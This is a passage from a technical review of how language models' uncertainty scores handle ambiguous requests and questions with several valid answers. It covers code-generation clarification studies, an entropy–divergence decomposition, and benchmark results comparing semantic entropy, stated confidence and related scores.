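The unclear version has more conflict than the clear one within every task. But across all six requests, the hard task's clear version has more conflict than two of the unclear ones, and the AUROC for ambiguity is 6/9, or 0.67.

Orchid's results have the same pattern. DeepSeek-V3's conflict rate was 17.1% on clear BigCodeBench tasks and 17.5% on unclear HumanEval+ tasks, so moving to harder tasks increased disagreement about as much as making the requests ambiguous did. CodeLlama solved only 6% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks, and half of all pairs conflicted on them, which left little room for ambiguity to increase disagreement. Yang and colleagues advise developers to treat strong disagreement as a warning that a request may be unclear. This is reasonable for tasks the model can normally do, but on a difficult task disagreement is just as likely to be a sign of bugs.

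### Asking the model about the request

A simpler approach is to ask a model whether a request is ambiguous. Yang and colleagues did this with the clear and unclear versions, and used GPT-4 to compare each reply with a reference explanation of the ambiguity. Claude-3.5 recognised 94 to 100% of the unclear versions, depending on the type. But its precision, the share of the requests it called ambiguous that were in fact unclear, was about 50%. Half the requests in each comparison were unclear, so a model that answered "ambiguous" every time would also have a precision of 50%.

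The other models weren't much better. DeepSeek-V3 had the most accurate result, on HumanEval+ requests with a missing detail. It flagged 88.4% of these as unclear, with a precision of 58.5%. These figures imply that it also flagged about 63% of the clear versions, for an overall accuracy of roughly 63%.

A model can recognise that a request is unclear without finding the unclear part. On BigCodeBench requests with ambiguous grammar, Claude-3.5 gave a general warning without identifying the source in 73.2% of cases. It only identified the source in 7.9%, and in 17.1% it identified the source and offered plausible interpretations or ways to clarify them. For phrases with several meanings, 61.0% of its replies did both.

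Models tend to make the opposite mistake when they can choose between asking a question and writing code. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 419 programming problems from which two doctoral students had deleted one to three necessary details. One resulting request was for "the square of A + B", which could mean $(A+B)^2$ or $A^2+B$. At each turn the model had to ask one question or submit its program. If its question matched one of the deleted details, the model received the answer.

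The problems needed an average of 1.65 questions.

| Model | Questions asked per problem | Pass@1, unclear request | Pass@1, complete request |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.54 | 39.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.22 | 29.8% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.29 | 38.2% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning | 0.24 | 34.3% | 50.0% |
| GPT-5, reasoning | 0.70 | 41.1% | 52.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually started coding without asking a question, with or without reasoning. Gemini asked more questions than necessary, but many weren't about the deleted details. Models found some kinds of gaps much more easily than others. Three of the five non-reasoning models always asked about missing numerical precision, while none asked about missing rules for comparing or ranking items more than 12.5% of the time.

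*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) reports better results from a test that directly asks for clarifying questions. GPT5-Coder's first reply covered 86.7% of the key points it needed to ask about. But every request in that test was unclear, so the score doesn't show whether the model would also ask needless questions about clear requests. Together, these studies suggest that how readily a model calls a request ambiguous depends heavily on what the prompt invites it to do.

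Deleting a detail doesn't always make a request ambiguous, either. One problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. When Fang and colleagues removed an example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, the model produced ABCCBA. The remaining text still asked for the *shortest* palindrome, so ABCCBA was wrong under any reading. The example had helped the model avoid a mistake, but it wasn't needed to make the request clear. Some of the fall in pass rates therefore reflects the loss of helpful hints rather than ambiguity, and the definition based on avoidable error has the same problem.

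### Questions prompted by disagreement

An earlier system treats disagreement between programs as a reason to ask the user. Mu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *ClarifyGPT*, start from the assumption that programs written for a clear request will behave alike even if their text differs. The system works in these steps:

1. A language model writes a few test inputs, and simple changes to them, such as adding 1 to a number or removing an item from a list, produce many more.
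2. The model writes several programs at a temperature of 0.8, and the system runs them all on these inputs.
3. If all the outputs match, the system returns one of the programs.
4. If they don't, it groups the programs by output and shows the model one program from each group. The model works out what they disagree about and writes questions for the user.
5. The system adds the answers to the request and generates a new program.

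The request "Write a function to sort a list of elements" doesn't specify a direction. Some sampled programs sort in ascending order and others in descending order, and the model can use this difference to ask which order the user wants. This makes comparing programs more useful than an ambiguity score, which is only a number and doesn't identify what is unclear.

Mu and colleagues tested the system on 427 short Python problems from a hand-checked version of MBPP. GPT-4's programs gave different outputs on 140 of them, and the system asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people with Python experience answered the questions. Pass@1 rose from 71.0% to 80.8%, compared with 73.8% for GPT-Engineer, a tool that asks questions about every request.

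The gain of nearly 10 points is about 42 more solved problems, so the questions made no net difference to roughly 100 of the 140. Some of those problems may have been clear from the start. Mu and colleagues had no labels for ambiguity and didn't check how many of the 140 requests had two readings. The people who answered the questions could also see each problem's tests, including the expected outputs, so their answers may have helped GPT-4 fix plain mistakes as well as misunderstandings. Asking after a disagreement improves the code, but this result doesn't show that disagreement identifies ambiguity.

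*Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements* (Jia, Morris and colleagues, 2025) points out that ClarifyGPT's rule is equivalent to flagging any request whose programs have a semantic entropy above zero, so one odd program among twenty is enough to flag a request. In the Roman numerals task, the five programs with unrelated bugs would trigger questions even though everyone understands the request.

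In experiments on HumanEval+, an automated version of ClarifyGPT modified 16% of the requests when Qwen2.5 wrote the programs and 36% when GPT-4o did. The requests were the same, so much of the difference must come from the models, though some may come from the sampling temperature, since each model used its own default. ClarifyGPT's rule for choosing which requests to modify therefore can't be measuring a property of the request alone.

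### One misreading shared by every program

ClarifyGPT asks no clarifying questions if every program makes the same assumption. Jia and colleagues describe a request to remove "repeating" connections from a graph, which could mean removing every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and removing the rest. The request included an example that supported the first reading, but all 20 of DeepSeek-V3's programs followed the second, so semantic entropy was 0 even though every program was wrong.

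Orchid contains similar cases. One unclear request is for the product of a number's digits, but the tests accept only the product of the odd digits. For 3526, the expected answer is 15, while multiplying all the digits gives 180. Most programmers would multiply all the digits, and a model probably would too. Its programs would then give the same outputs and all fail the tests.

*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) examined how three coding models handle requests that lack necessary information. The models often settled on a single wrong interpretation, which the paper calls semantic collapse, so grouping their programs by behaviour revealed no disagreement. Earlier work had assumed that programs that all behaved the same way were mostly correct. The study found that collapse also happens on tasks that the model fails, where a warning would be most useful.

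Sampling at a higher temperature may change only the details of the code and still miss one interpretation of the request. *ODIN* (2025) studied database questions in which the user's words could match two parts of the database. Methods designed to increase diversity usually found one of the two correct queries, but they found both much less often because their further attempts tended to be minor variations on the first. To get queries that differ in meaning, ODIN hides parts of the database's structure from the model so that it has to use the alternatives.

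Standard tests accept only one interpretation of a request, so *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) gives each task two reference programs, one for each defensible choice, and treats both as correct. A researcher can then run the sampled programs and see whether they include both choices, only one, or something that fits neither.

Examples in the request can sometimes expose a shared misreading without any extra tests. Jia and colleagues built a system called SpecFix that compares sampled programs with one another and with those examples. If some programs match the examples, it rewrites the request to favour the largest matching group. If none do, it repairs a program until it matches, then rewrites the request to describe what the repaired program does. For the graph, SpecFix rewrote the request to specify that only connections appearing exactly once should be kept, and DeepSeek-V3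 then got it right every time.

With GPT-4o on HumanEval+, rewriting requests only to make the programs agree with each other raised pass@1 by 0.9%. Rewriting them only to make the programs match the user's examples raised it by 4.2%, and doing both raised it by 6.8%. Matching the examples was therefore the better target, at least on a benchmark where nearly every request includes one. In the file names task, a single example with "file2" before "file10" would show that all ten programs used the wrong order.

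## Questions with known answer distributions: why spread stops showing a lack of knowledge

A well-informed model should sometimes vary its answers. Suppose a question has two right answers, and well-informed sources give one 60% of the time and the other 40%. A model that has learned this will split its samples 60/40, but a model that is unsure between a right answer and a wrong one may produce the same split. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with two medical questions. The question of which hormone people with type 1 diabetes lack has one answer, insulin, so varied answers show a lack of knowledge. Several drugs treat type 2 diabetes, so varied answers to a question about treating it may be right. The paper estimates how much the answers to each question ought to vary, then tests whether uncertainty scores detect departures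 from that amount.

### Splitting the total uncertainty

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over the possible answers, grouped by meaning, and let $p$ be the model's distribution over the same answers. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy of the two, a definition that Tomov and colleagues adapted from *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024). It is the average of $-\ln p(y)$ when the answers $y$ come from the true distribution. Adding and subtracting $\ln p^*(y)$ inside the sum splits it in two:

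$$\underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p(y)}_{\text{total uncertainty}} = \underbrace{-\sum_y p^*(y)\ln p^*(y)}_{\text{true entropy}} + \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\ln\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The true entropy is the variation that would remain in a perfectly informed model's answers. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero only if the model's distribution matches the true one. It represents the knowledge gap, assuming better training could remove any mismatch.

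The older formula, which compares many parameter settings, assigns zero epistemic uncertainty to a single deployed model. This formula can assign a nonzero value because it compares the model with an outside reference. But computing the divergence requires knowing $p^*$, so in practice a system has to estimate the divergence from something else, usually the spread of the samples.

Here are four invented cases with two possible answers, with entropies in nats.

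| True split | Model's split | Model's entropy | True entropy | Divergence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100/0 | 99/1 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100/0 | 60/40 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 60/40 | 60/40 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 60/40 | 99/1 | 0.06 | 0.67 | 1.18 | 1.85 |

When a question has only one right answer, the model with the higher entropy has the larger knowledge gap. But when the true split is 60/40, the model that varies its answers has no knowledge gap, and the model that nearly always gives the same answer has the largest divergence in the table.

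### Why spread works when one answer is right

If only the answer $y^*$ is right, the true entropy is 0 and the divergence reduces to $-\ln p(y^*)$. High entropy then guarantees a knowledge gap. With two possible answers, an entropy of at least 0.5 means that neither has a probability above 0.80, so the divergence is at least $-\ln 0.80 \approx 0.22$.

Low entropy gives a weaker assurance, because the samples look the same whether the most likely answer is right or wrong. An entropy of at most 0.5 means that one answer has a probability of at least 0.80. The divergence is at most 0.22 if that answer is right. If it is wrong, the right answer has a probability of at most 0.20 and the divergence is at least 1.61.

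Tomov and colleagues can therefore show only that the bad case is rare for a good model. With one right answer, the divergence on a question is also the model's loss on it, so a model with a low average loss can't often be confidently wrong. Write $D$ for the divergence, $\bar L$ for the average loss, $\delta$ for the entropy limit, and $\gamma$ for the smallest top probability that this limit allows:

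$$P\big(D \le -\ln\gamma \,\big|\, H(p)\le\delta\big) \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{\bar L}{-\ln(1-\gamma)\;P(H(p)\le\delta)}$$

Suppose 80% of the questions have an entropy of at most 0.5, which makes $\gamma$ 0.80. With an average loss of 0.2, at least 84% of those questions have a divergence of at most 0.22. With an average loss of 1, the guaranteed share falls to 22%. So low spread is reassuring only if the model already does well on similar questions. The repeated wrong answers that Tan and colleagues collected are exceptions that this bound allows.

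### Why the guarantee fails with several right answers

Spread can fail for any model distribution $p$ over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals $p$, the divergence is 0. If the only right answer is the one with the lowest probability under $p$, the divergence is at least $\ln K$, because the smallest of $K$ probabilities can't exceed $1/K$. Any score computed from $p$ alone, including spread, has the same value in both cases. For the model that splits 60/40, the divergence is 0 in the first case and 0.92 in the second.

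This applies to semantic entropy, agreement, sampling repetition, sampling diversity and likelihood. Drawing more samples improves the estimate of $p$ but gives no information about $p^*$.

The proof shows what can happen but doesn't establish how often it does. If nearly all the questions a system receives have one right answer, entropy is still mostly useful. Tomov and colleagues add that the difficulty comes from not knowing the true entropy. If a developer knew that every question had evenly balanced right answers, low entropy would be a reliable sign of a knowledge gap. The proof also doesn't cover stated confidence or self-verification, which come from different prompts and so aren't functions of $p$. The study didn't test either one.

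### Using several models

Researchers often estimate a knowledge gap by applying the older formula to several models. Its epistemic term, the mutual information, is the entropy of the models' average distribution minus the average of their individual entropies. Suppose one model splits 90/10 between two answers and another splits 30/70. Their average is 60/40, and the mutual information is about 0.2 nats.

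Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the models' average distribution. When only one answer is right, high mutual information therefore implies high entropy and so a large divergence. When several answers are right, high entropy no longer implies a large divergence, because an average of 60/40 may be exactly right. The divergence can also be large when mutual information is 0. For example, if two models both split 99/1 and the true split is 60/40, the divergence is 1.18.

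Disagreement between models still proves that at least one of them has a gap, even if their average has none, because two different distributions can't both equal $p^*$. This matters when a system shows users a single model's answer. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compared five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Disagreement between models separated right answers from wrong ones best when a model's own samples agreed, which is where semantic entropy doesn't help. But it was most informative on tasks with a unique correct answer, as the theory would predict.

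### Estimating the true distribution from Wikipedia

To measure the divergence on real questions, Tomov and colleagues needed a value of $p^*$ for each one. They built AmbigQA\* from AmbigQA, and MAQA\* from MAQA, a 2024 collection of clear questions with several right answers.

GPT-4.1-mini first rewrote each question to ask for exactly one answer, so "What are the essential components of the fire triangle?" became "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The model also picked a keyword from each question. A program then searched 65 million short passages of English Wikipedia for those containing both the keyword and one of the answers. A passage can contain both without stating the fact, for example by mentioning that Steve Jobs was chief executive of Apple but not that he founded it. Gemma 3 12B Instruct therefore checked the passages and kept only those that supported the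 answer.

Tomov and colleagues used each answer's share of the remaining passages as its true probability. For one question, the answers heat, fuel and oxygen had 31, 32 and 25 passages, so they are almost equally likely. For a question asking for a princess in the film *Frozen*, Elsa had 188 passages and Anna 91, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33 and a true entropy of 0.63. They dropped any question that had an answer with no passages, which left 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*, with mean true entropies of 1.11 and 0.64.

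The rewritten request for "one princess in *Frozen*" is clear but has two right answers. The paper's title says that uncertainty estimates fail "under ambiguity", but by the definitions used here, its data mostly consist of clear questions with several valid answers, even in AmbigQA\*.

### Scores with and without several right answers

Tomov and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 14B. They estimated each model's distribution from 30 samples per question, grouped by meaning, and then measured how well each score ranked the questions by divergence. Their measure, concordance, is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher score also has the larger divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 corresponds to guessing, but concordance measures how well a score predicts the size of the knowledge gap rather than whether an answer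 is right.

The table gives the range over the six models. Mutual information combines the three base models or the three tuned ones.

| Score | TriviaQA (one right answer) | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the most likely output | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| SAR (similarity between samples, weighted by relevance) | 0.73–0.86 | 0.51–0.62 | 0.57–0.67 |
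| Iterative prompting | 0.69–0.90 | 0.53–0.60 | 0.56–0.66 |
| Linear predictor on internal states | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Small neural network on internal states | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |
| Mutual information across three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |

Every score did worse when questions had several right answers. Mutual information fell furthest, from among the best on TriviaQA to no better than guessing on MAQA\*. The predictors trained on internal states did slightly better on MAQA\*. The proof doesn't rule out that such predictors could work, since internal states may contain information that the answers don't, but these predictors used little of it.

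Iterative prompting fails even though its inventors designed it for questions with several answers. It puts a possible answer into the prompt and measures how much the model's answer changes, on the theory that a model that knows the facts will not change its answer. Tomov and colleagues think this assumption is too strong, since earlier research shows that models often follow misleading text in a prompt.

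The paper's description of performance on ambiguous data as close to random is fair for MAQA\* but too harsh for AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues split the questions into those with a divergence above and below $\ln 2$, and tested how well uncertainty scores separated the two groups. Semantic entropy from the base version of Gemma 3 12B had an AUROC of 0.93 on TriviaQA, 0.56 on MAQA\* and 0.75 on AmbigQA\*. They attribute the higher figure on AmbigQA\* to its many questions with a true entropy near zero, which fits the theory. In general, performance fell steadily as the true entropy rose, and on the questions with the highest true entropy, several scores tended to be lower where the knowledge gap was larger.

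Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the concordance of semantic entropy rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. A small model has often learned none of the right answers, so its samples scatter and its divergence is large. A larger model has learned more of them, and its remaining spread is a weaker sign of what it hasn't learned. Nobody has repeated the test on the largest current models, but this trend gives no reason to expect better results from them.

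### Is frequency in text the right standard?

The instruction-tuned models gave a single answer to most questions, even when several answers were right, which Tomov and colleagues call an undesirable collapse. A model that answers "Elsa" in all 30 samples is right every time and may also know that Anna is a princess, yet its divergence is about 0.89. That figure depends on the probability assigned to answers that never appear. Tomov and colleagues use 0.01, because the divergence would be infinite if the model's probability for Anna were zero. With 0.001, it would be about 1.65.

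The divergence therefore measures whether a model reproduces certain proportions, which isn't quite the same as what it knows. Tomov and colleagues defend the proportions by arguing that an ideal model would converge to the distribution of its training text. They also show that models do better on questions whose facts appear more often. But they concede that no one has shown language models approaching the counted frequencies as data grows. The argument is weaker still for tuned models, because developers train them further to change how they respond.

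Frequencies in text can also misrepresent the world. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) explains that writers leave out the obvious and dwell on the unusual, so how often texts describe an event is a poor guide to how often it happens. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) raises this objection against an earlier study of the colours of objects, which took its ground truth from word pairs in Wikipedia. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found signs that very large models can overcome some of this bias. If so, a model could become more accurate about the world and score worse, because its answers would no longer match the counts from text.

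Frequencies are an even worse guide to what a user meant. An older *Fallout* game may have far more written about it than the latest one, but that doesn't make it the likelier meaning of "the new *Fallout* game". Tomov and colleagues repeated their analysis with counts from two other text collections, RedPajama and the Pile, and got similar distributions and scores. This shows that the counts are stable, but not that counting is the right method, since all three sources are text.

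Knowing the right proportions still wouldn't separate an unclear request from one with several valid answers. If $z$ is what the user meant, the true entropy has two parts:

$$H(y) = H(y \mid z) + I(y;z)$$

The meaning of "one princess in *Frozen*" is clear, so all the entropy is in $H(y \mid z)$, the variation that remains once the meaning is fixed. The first Harry Potter film has one release date per country, so when a question asks for the date without naming a country, all the entropy is in $I(y;z)$, which a clarifying question would remove. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) develops a split that includes the user's intent as something the model can't observe. MAQA\* and AmbigQA\* don't record intent.

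Simulation can replace estimated proportions with exact ones. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses three small simulated worlds whose rules the researchers wrote. In the peer review world, a committee accepts or rejects papers, and a model reads a memo that omits some of the facts behind the decision. Adding up the probabilities of all the hidden states that fit the memo gives the exact chance of acceptance, for example 0.860. Dai and colleagues scored 16 models by the divergence between the exact probability and the one each model reported. GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest divergence on peer review, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest on the other two worlds. But the benchmark tests reported probabilities, not the spread of samples, and the uncertainty comes from withheld facts rather than an unclear request.

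These objections weaken the scores in the table as evidence about knowledge, especially for tuned models. They don't affect the proof, which holds for any model distribution $p$ regardless of how researchers estimate $p^*$.

### Why an earlier study found spread useful

The original *MAQA* study reached a more hopeful conclusion about many of the same questions. Its 2,042 questions cover world knowledge, mathematics and common sense, and each has a complete list of right answers. Models had to give every right answer, and the uncertainty scores were tested on how well they predicted whether the models' answers were correct. The table shows average AUROCs, with single-answer questions from other datasets for comparison. The models differ somewhat between rows.

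| Score | World knowledge, one answer | World knowledge, several | Mathematics, one answer | Mathematics, several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of each answer's first token | 0.749 | 0.682 | 0.631 | 0.613 |
| Consistency of five samples | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.927 | 0.913 |
| Stated confidence | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.638 | 0.636 |

Token entropy lost some of its value on world knowledge, but consistency barely changed. The instruction to list everything probably explains much of this. One question asks for the three judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. If it asked for only one, a model could correctly give a different name each time. Because it asks for all three, the names should be the same each time, and differences between lists show a gap in the model's knowledge. Asking for the full list leaves only one right answer, which is the condition under which spread works. Tomov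 and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't cover this kind of task.

The two studies also measure success differently. The model that always answers "Elsa" has no spread and is always right, so its low uncertainty counts as correct in a test of error prediction but as a mistake in a test based on divergence. This difference also explains how consistency could reach an AUROC of 0.825 on AmbigQA questions with several answers in *MAQA*, and repetition 0.821 in Cole and colleagues' study, while nothing in Tomov and colleagues' table exceeds 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. Error prediction is the more relevant test for a user who wants the name of one princess. The proportions matter more when one answer stands in for many, for instance if a clinic asks a model which treatments its patients are likely to be taking.

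Spread may also fail to predict errors when a question has many right answers that are about equally likely. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues, 2026) groups MAQA\* questions by true entropy and measures how well semantic entropy detects errors. The AUROC was 0.74 for true entropies below 0.5 and 0.52 for those of 1.5 or more. These figures come from classifiers built on DistilBERT, a small model that doesn't generate text, so they are only tentative evidence about chatbots.

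To address this, Mukherjee and colleagues train separate parts of a model to predict its errors and the true entropy, so that neither estimate has to come from the answer distribution. With this method, error detection fell less, from 0.76 to 0.65. But the training requires known answer distributions, which are available only for a few datasets like these.

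## Three versions of the same question: knowledge gaps, several valid answers and ambiguity compared

The datasets from Tomov and colleagues don't record what a user meant, so they can't show whether uncertainty scores differ between unclear questions and clear ones with several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* makes that comparison using three versions of each question: one with a single right answer, one with several, and one that nobody can answer without more information. The topic stays the same across versions, so a difference in scores is more likely to come from the source of the uncertainty than from the subject.

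### Building the triplets

Goloburda and colleagues started with 592 questions from MAQA, including one that asks for the names of the two main factions in the English Civil War. GPT-5 made the version with several valid answers by rewriting each question to ask for only one of them. For the single-answer version, the researchers picked one valid answer at random and GPT-5 added a clue that ruled out the rest. GPT-5 then made the ambiguous version by removing a key detail from the single-answer version, usually by replacing a name with a vague expression.

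In the table, the second question comes from the dataset, and the other two are invented examples that follow the same recipe.

| Version | Question | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | "Which side did Oliver Cromwell fight for in the English Civil War?" | The Parliamentarians |
| Several valid answers | "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." | The Parliamentarians or the Royalists |
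| Ambiguous | "Which side did the general fight for in the civil war?" | Asking which general or which war |

Graduate students in machine learning and language processing checked every version. They searched Google to confirm that each single-answer question had one reading and that its answer was right. For questions with several valid answers, they checked that every listed answer still fit. An ambiguous question had to be impossible to answer as written but resolvable with one specific follow-up question.

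| Version | Accepted | Accepted after edits | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 497 | 67 | 28 |
| Several valid answers | 543 | 48 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 348 | 218 | 26 |

GPT-5 was bad at writing ambiguous questions. With loose instructions, it reduced many of them to "Who said that?", and with strict ones, it left in so much context that the question was still answerable. People had to rewrite many of these questions. A triplet stayed in only if all three of its versions did, which left 539 triplets, or 1,617 questions.

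### Sixteen scores and a strict grading rule

Five models answered the questions: Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen-2.5-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1. Each of the 16 uncertainty scores used token probabilities, disagreement among samples, a combination of the two, or stated confidence. Semantic entropy counts as a combination here because this version weights meanings by the probabilities of the samples. Stated confidence came from a second query after the answer.

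GPT-5 graded the answers. On ambiguous questions, it marked a reply right if the model only asked for more information, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. It marked a specific answer wrong even if the model also asked for clarification. A person regraded 50 answers per model for each version and agreed with GPT-5 at least 98% of the time.

Goloburda and colleagues measured PRR in four tests. The first used the clear single-answer questions, and the second used the questions with several valid answers. The third mixed the ambiguous questions with the clear single-answer ones, because the models answered nearly all the ambiguous questions, so nearly every response was wrong and there was little to rank within that set alone. The fourth combined all three versions.

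Under the strict grading rule, ambiguous questions account for most of the errors in the mixed test. Gemma got 167 of the clear questions wrong and answered all 539 ambiguous ones, each of which counts as an error, so ambiguous questions make up about 76% of its errors. GPT-4.1 got only 28 clear questions wrong, so ambiguous questions make up about 95% of its errors.

### Average results and differences between models

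The table shows PRR averaged over the five models.

| Score | Clear, one answer | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 | 0.379 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Average dissimilarity of samples | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 | 0.336 |
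| Number of meaning groups | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 | 0.308 |

Semantic density measures how much of the samples' probability lies close in meaning to the greedy answer. It was the best score on clear questions but not in any other test. All 16 scores had lower averages in the three harder tests than on clear questions alone. Answer length doesn't explain this, since each model's answers were about equally long for all three versions.

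The averages conceal large differences between models, as the PRR for two of the scores shows.

| Model | Semantic entropy: clear | Several | Clear and ambiguous | Stated confidence: clear | Several | Clear and ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.333 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.415 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
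| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 | 0.764 | 0.076 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 | 0.855 | 0.295 | 0.305 |

When questions had several valid answers, semantic entropy's PRR fell little for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and for Qwen, but it fell by two thirds for the larger Llama. Goloburda and colleagues suggest that a small model may have learned only one of the valid answers and keep returning it, while a large one has learned several and divides its samples among them. Semantic entropy also performed worse on MAQA\* as Gemma 3 models grew, which fits this explanation. GPT-4.1's figures on clear questions are imprecise because they depend on how the scores ranked only 28 wrong answers.

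### Right answers that look doubtful

Suppose a question has $N$ valid answers and a model considers them equally likely. Each has a probability of $1/N$, so a score based on likelihood gives

$$U = -\ln\frac{1}{N} = \ln N$$

Semantic entropy has the same value, because it averages this quantity over the answers. For the two Civil War factions, that is 0.69.

Suppose a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle and answers heat, fuel and oxygen a third of the time each. Every answer is correct, yet the entropy is $\ln 3$, or 1.10. If the same model answers a clear question correctly in 60% of its samples and gives one particular wrong answer in the rest, the entropy is only 0.67. A system that discards the answers with the highest entropy first would discard the correct fire triangle answer before the one with a 40% chance of being wrong.

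Combining token probabilities with disagreement among samples doesn't solve this, because both signals rise for the same reason. Semantic density scored 0.064 higher than likelihood on clear questions and 0.025 lower on questions with several answers.

The failure of stated confidence is harder to explain, because a model could say it is 95% sure of "heat" however often it says "oxygen" in other samples. The model may treat the request for a probability as asking whether its guess is the one answer the questioner expects. Or some of the "errors" may be right answers. The grader marked an answer wrong if it wasn't on MAQA's list, and the students checked that the listed answers fit the question, not that the list was complete. A strong model that confidently gave a valid but unlisted answer would therefore look overconfident. The study's check on GPT-5's grading wouldn't reveal this, since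 the person who did it followed the same guidelines. With Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.519 on these questions, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.819 on clear ones. Incomplete lists could explain some of that fall, but probably not all of it.

### How low uncertainty is on ambiguous questions

If a user asks which side "the general" fought for in "the civil war", a model may assume the user means Ulysses S. Grant and answer "the Union" in all ten samples. Because the samples agree, the estimated uncertainty is low, even though the user may have meant Cromwell. Goloburda and colleagues describe this as ambiguity deflating uncertainty estimates, whereas having several valid answers inflates them.

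In that description, "low" means only that ambiguous questions tended to get lower uncertainty than clear questions the model got wrong. This leaves open how they compare with clear questions the model got right, and a system needs that comparison to decide when to stop and ask.

The study's AUROC figures allow an estimate. The errors in the mixed test are of two kinds: $W$ wrong answers to clear questions and 539 answered ambiguous questions. As with repeated and scattered errors, the overall AUROC is a weighted average of the figures for the two kinds. The figure for wrong answers is known from the test on clear questions alone, so the one for ambiguous questions follows:

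$$A_{\text{ambiguous}} = \frac{(W+539)\,A_{\text{mixed}} - W\,A_{\text{clear}}}{539}$$

For semantic entropy with Gemma, this gives (706 × 0.734 − 167 × 0.804)/539 ≈ 0.71. The next table shows how often semantic entropy is higher for each kind of error than for a right answer to a clear question. The last column is approximate.

| Model | Wrong answer to a clear question | Answered ambiguous question |
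|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 80% | 71% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 85% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 73% | 71% |

Spread for ambiguous questions thus falls between its levels for right and wrong answers to clear ones, and for GPT-4.1 it is almost as high as for the wrong answers. Ambiguity and several valid answers both tend to raise spread above its level for a right answer to a clear question, so calling the two failures opposite is a little misleading. They differ in what a system should do about the rise. Any rise is a false alarm when the user would accept either faction, whereas the rise for "the general" is justified but often too small.

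The same figures imply a rough upper limit on how well semantic entropy could separate ambiguous questions from all the clear ones. If an ambiguous question has higher entropy than a wrongly answered clear one no more than half the time, the AUROC is at most about 0.65 for Gemma and 0.7 for the other two models. That would still be better than the 0.49 to 0.56 that Chen and colleagues found for AmbigQA questions with a passage attached. The AUROC would fall if the clear questions included ones with several valid answers, because a system that treated spread as a sign of ambiguity might mistake these for ambiguous questions and ask the user which of the two factions they wanted named.

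Deleting names to create the ambiguous questions may have made them easier to detect. A reader can tell that "the general" is unidentified without knowing any history, whereas many natural ambiguities don't show in the wording. For example, a question about Clay Matthews doesn't reveal that two football players have that name. A deleted name can also leave a model with dozens of candidates, which should scatter its samples more than the two or so readings of a typical AmbigQA question. However, people rarely ask about "the general" without context, and in a real conversation an earlier message would often have identified him.

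### Why a model settles on one reading

A model may give consistent answers to an ambiguous question because it has learned only one of the possible answers. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. A model that has learned only about the later film can answer "Scarlett Johansson" every time without having rejected the other answer. The question is still ambiguous, but sampling doesn't reveal this because the model has no second answer to give.

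Tang and colleagues therefore distinguish how ambiguous a question is from how much of it a given model can answer. On AmbigQA, larger models generally knew more of the valid answers, but even the strongest one tested fell well short of the full set. This means low spread on an ambiguous question can reflect a knowledge gap, although knowledge gaps are usually assumed to produce high spread.

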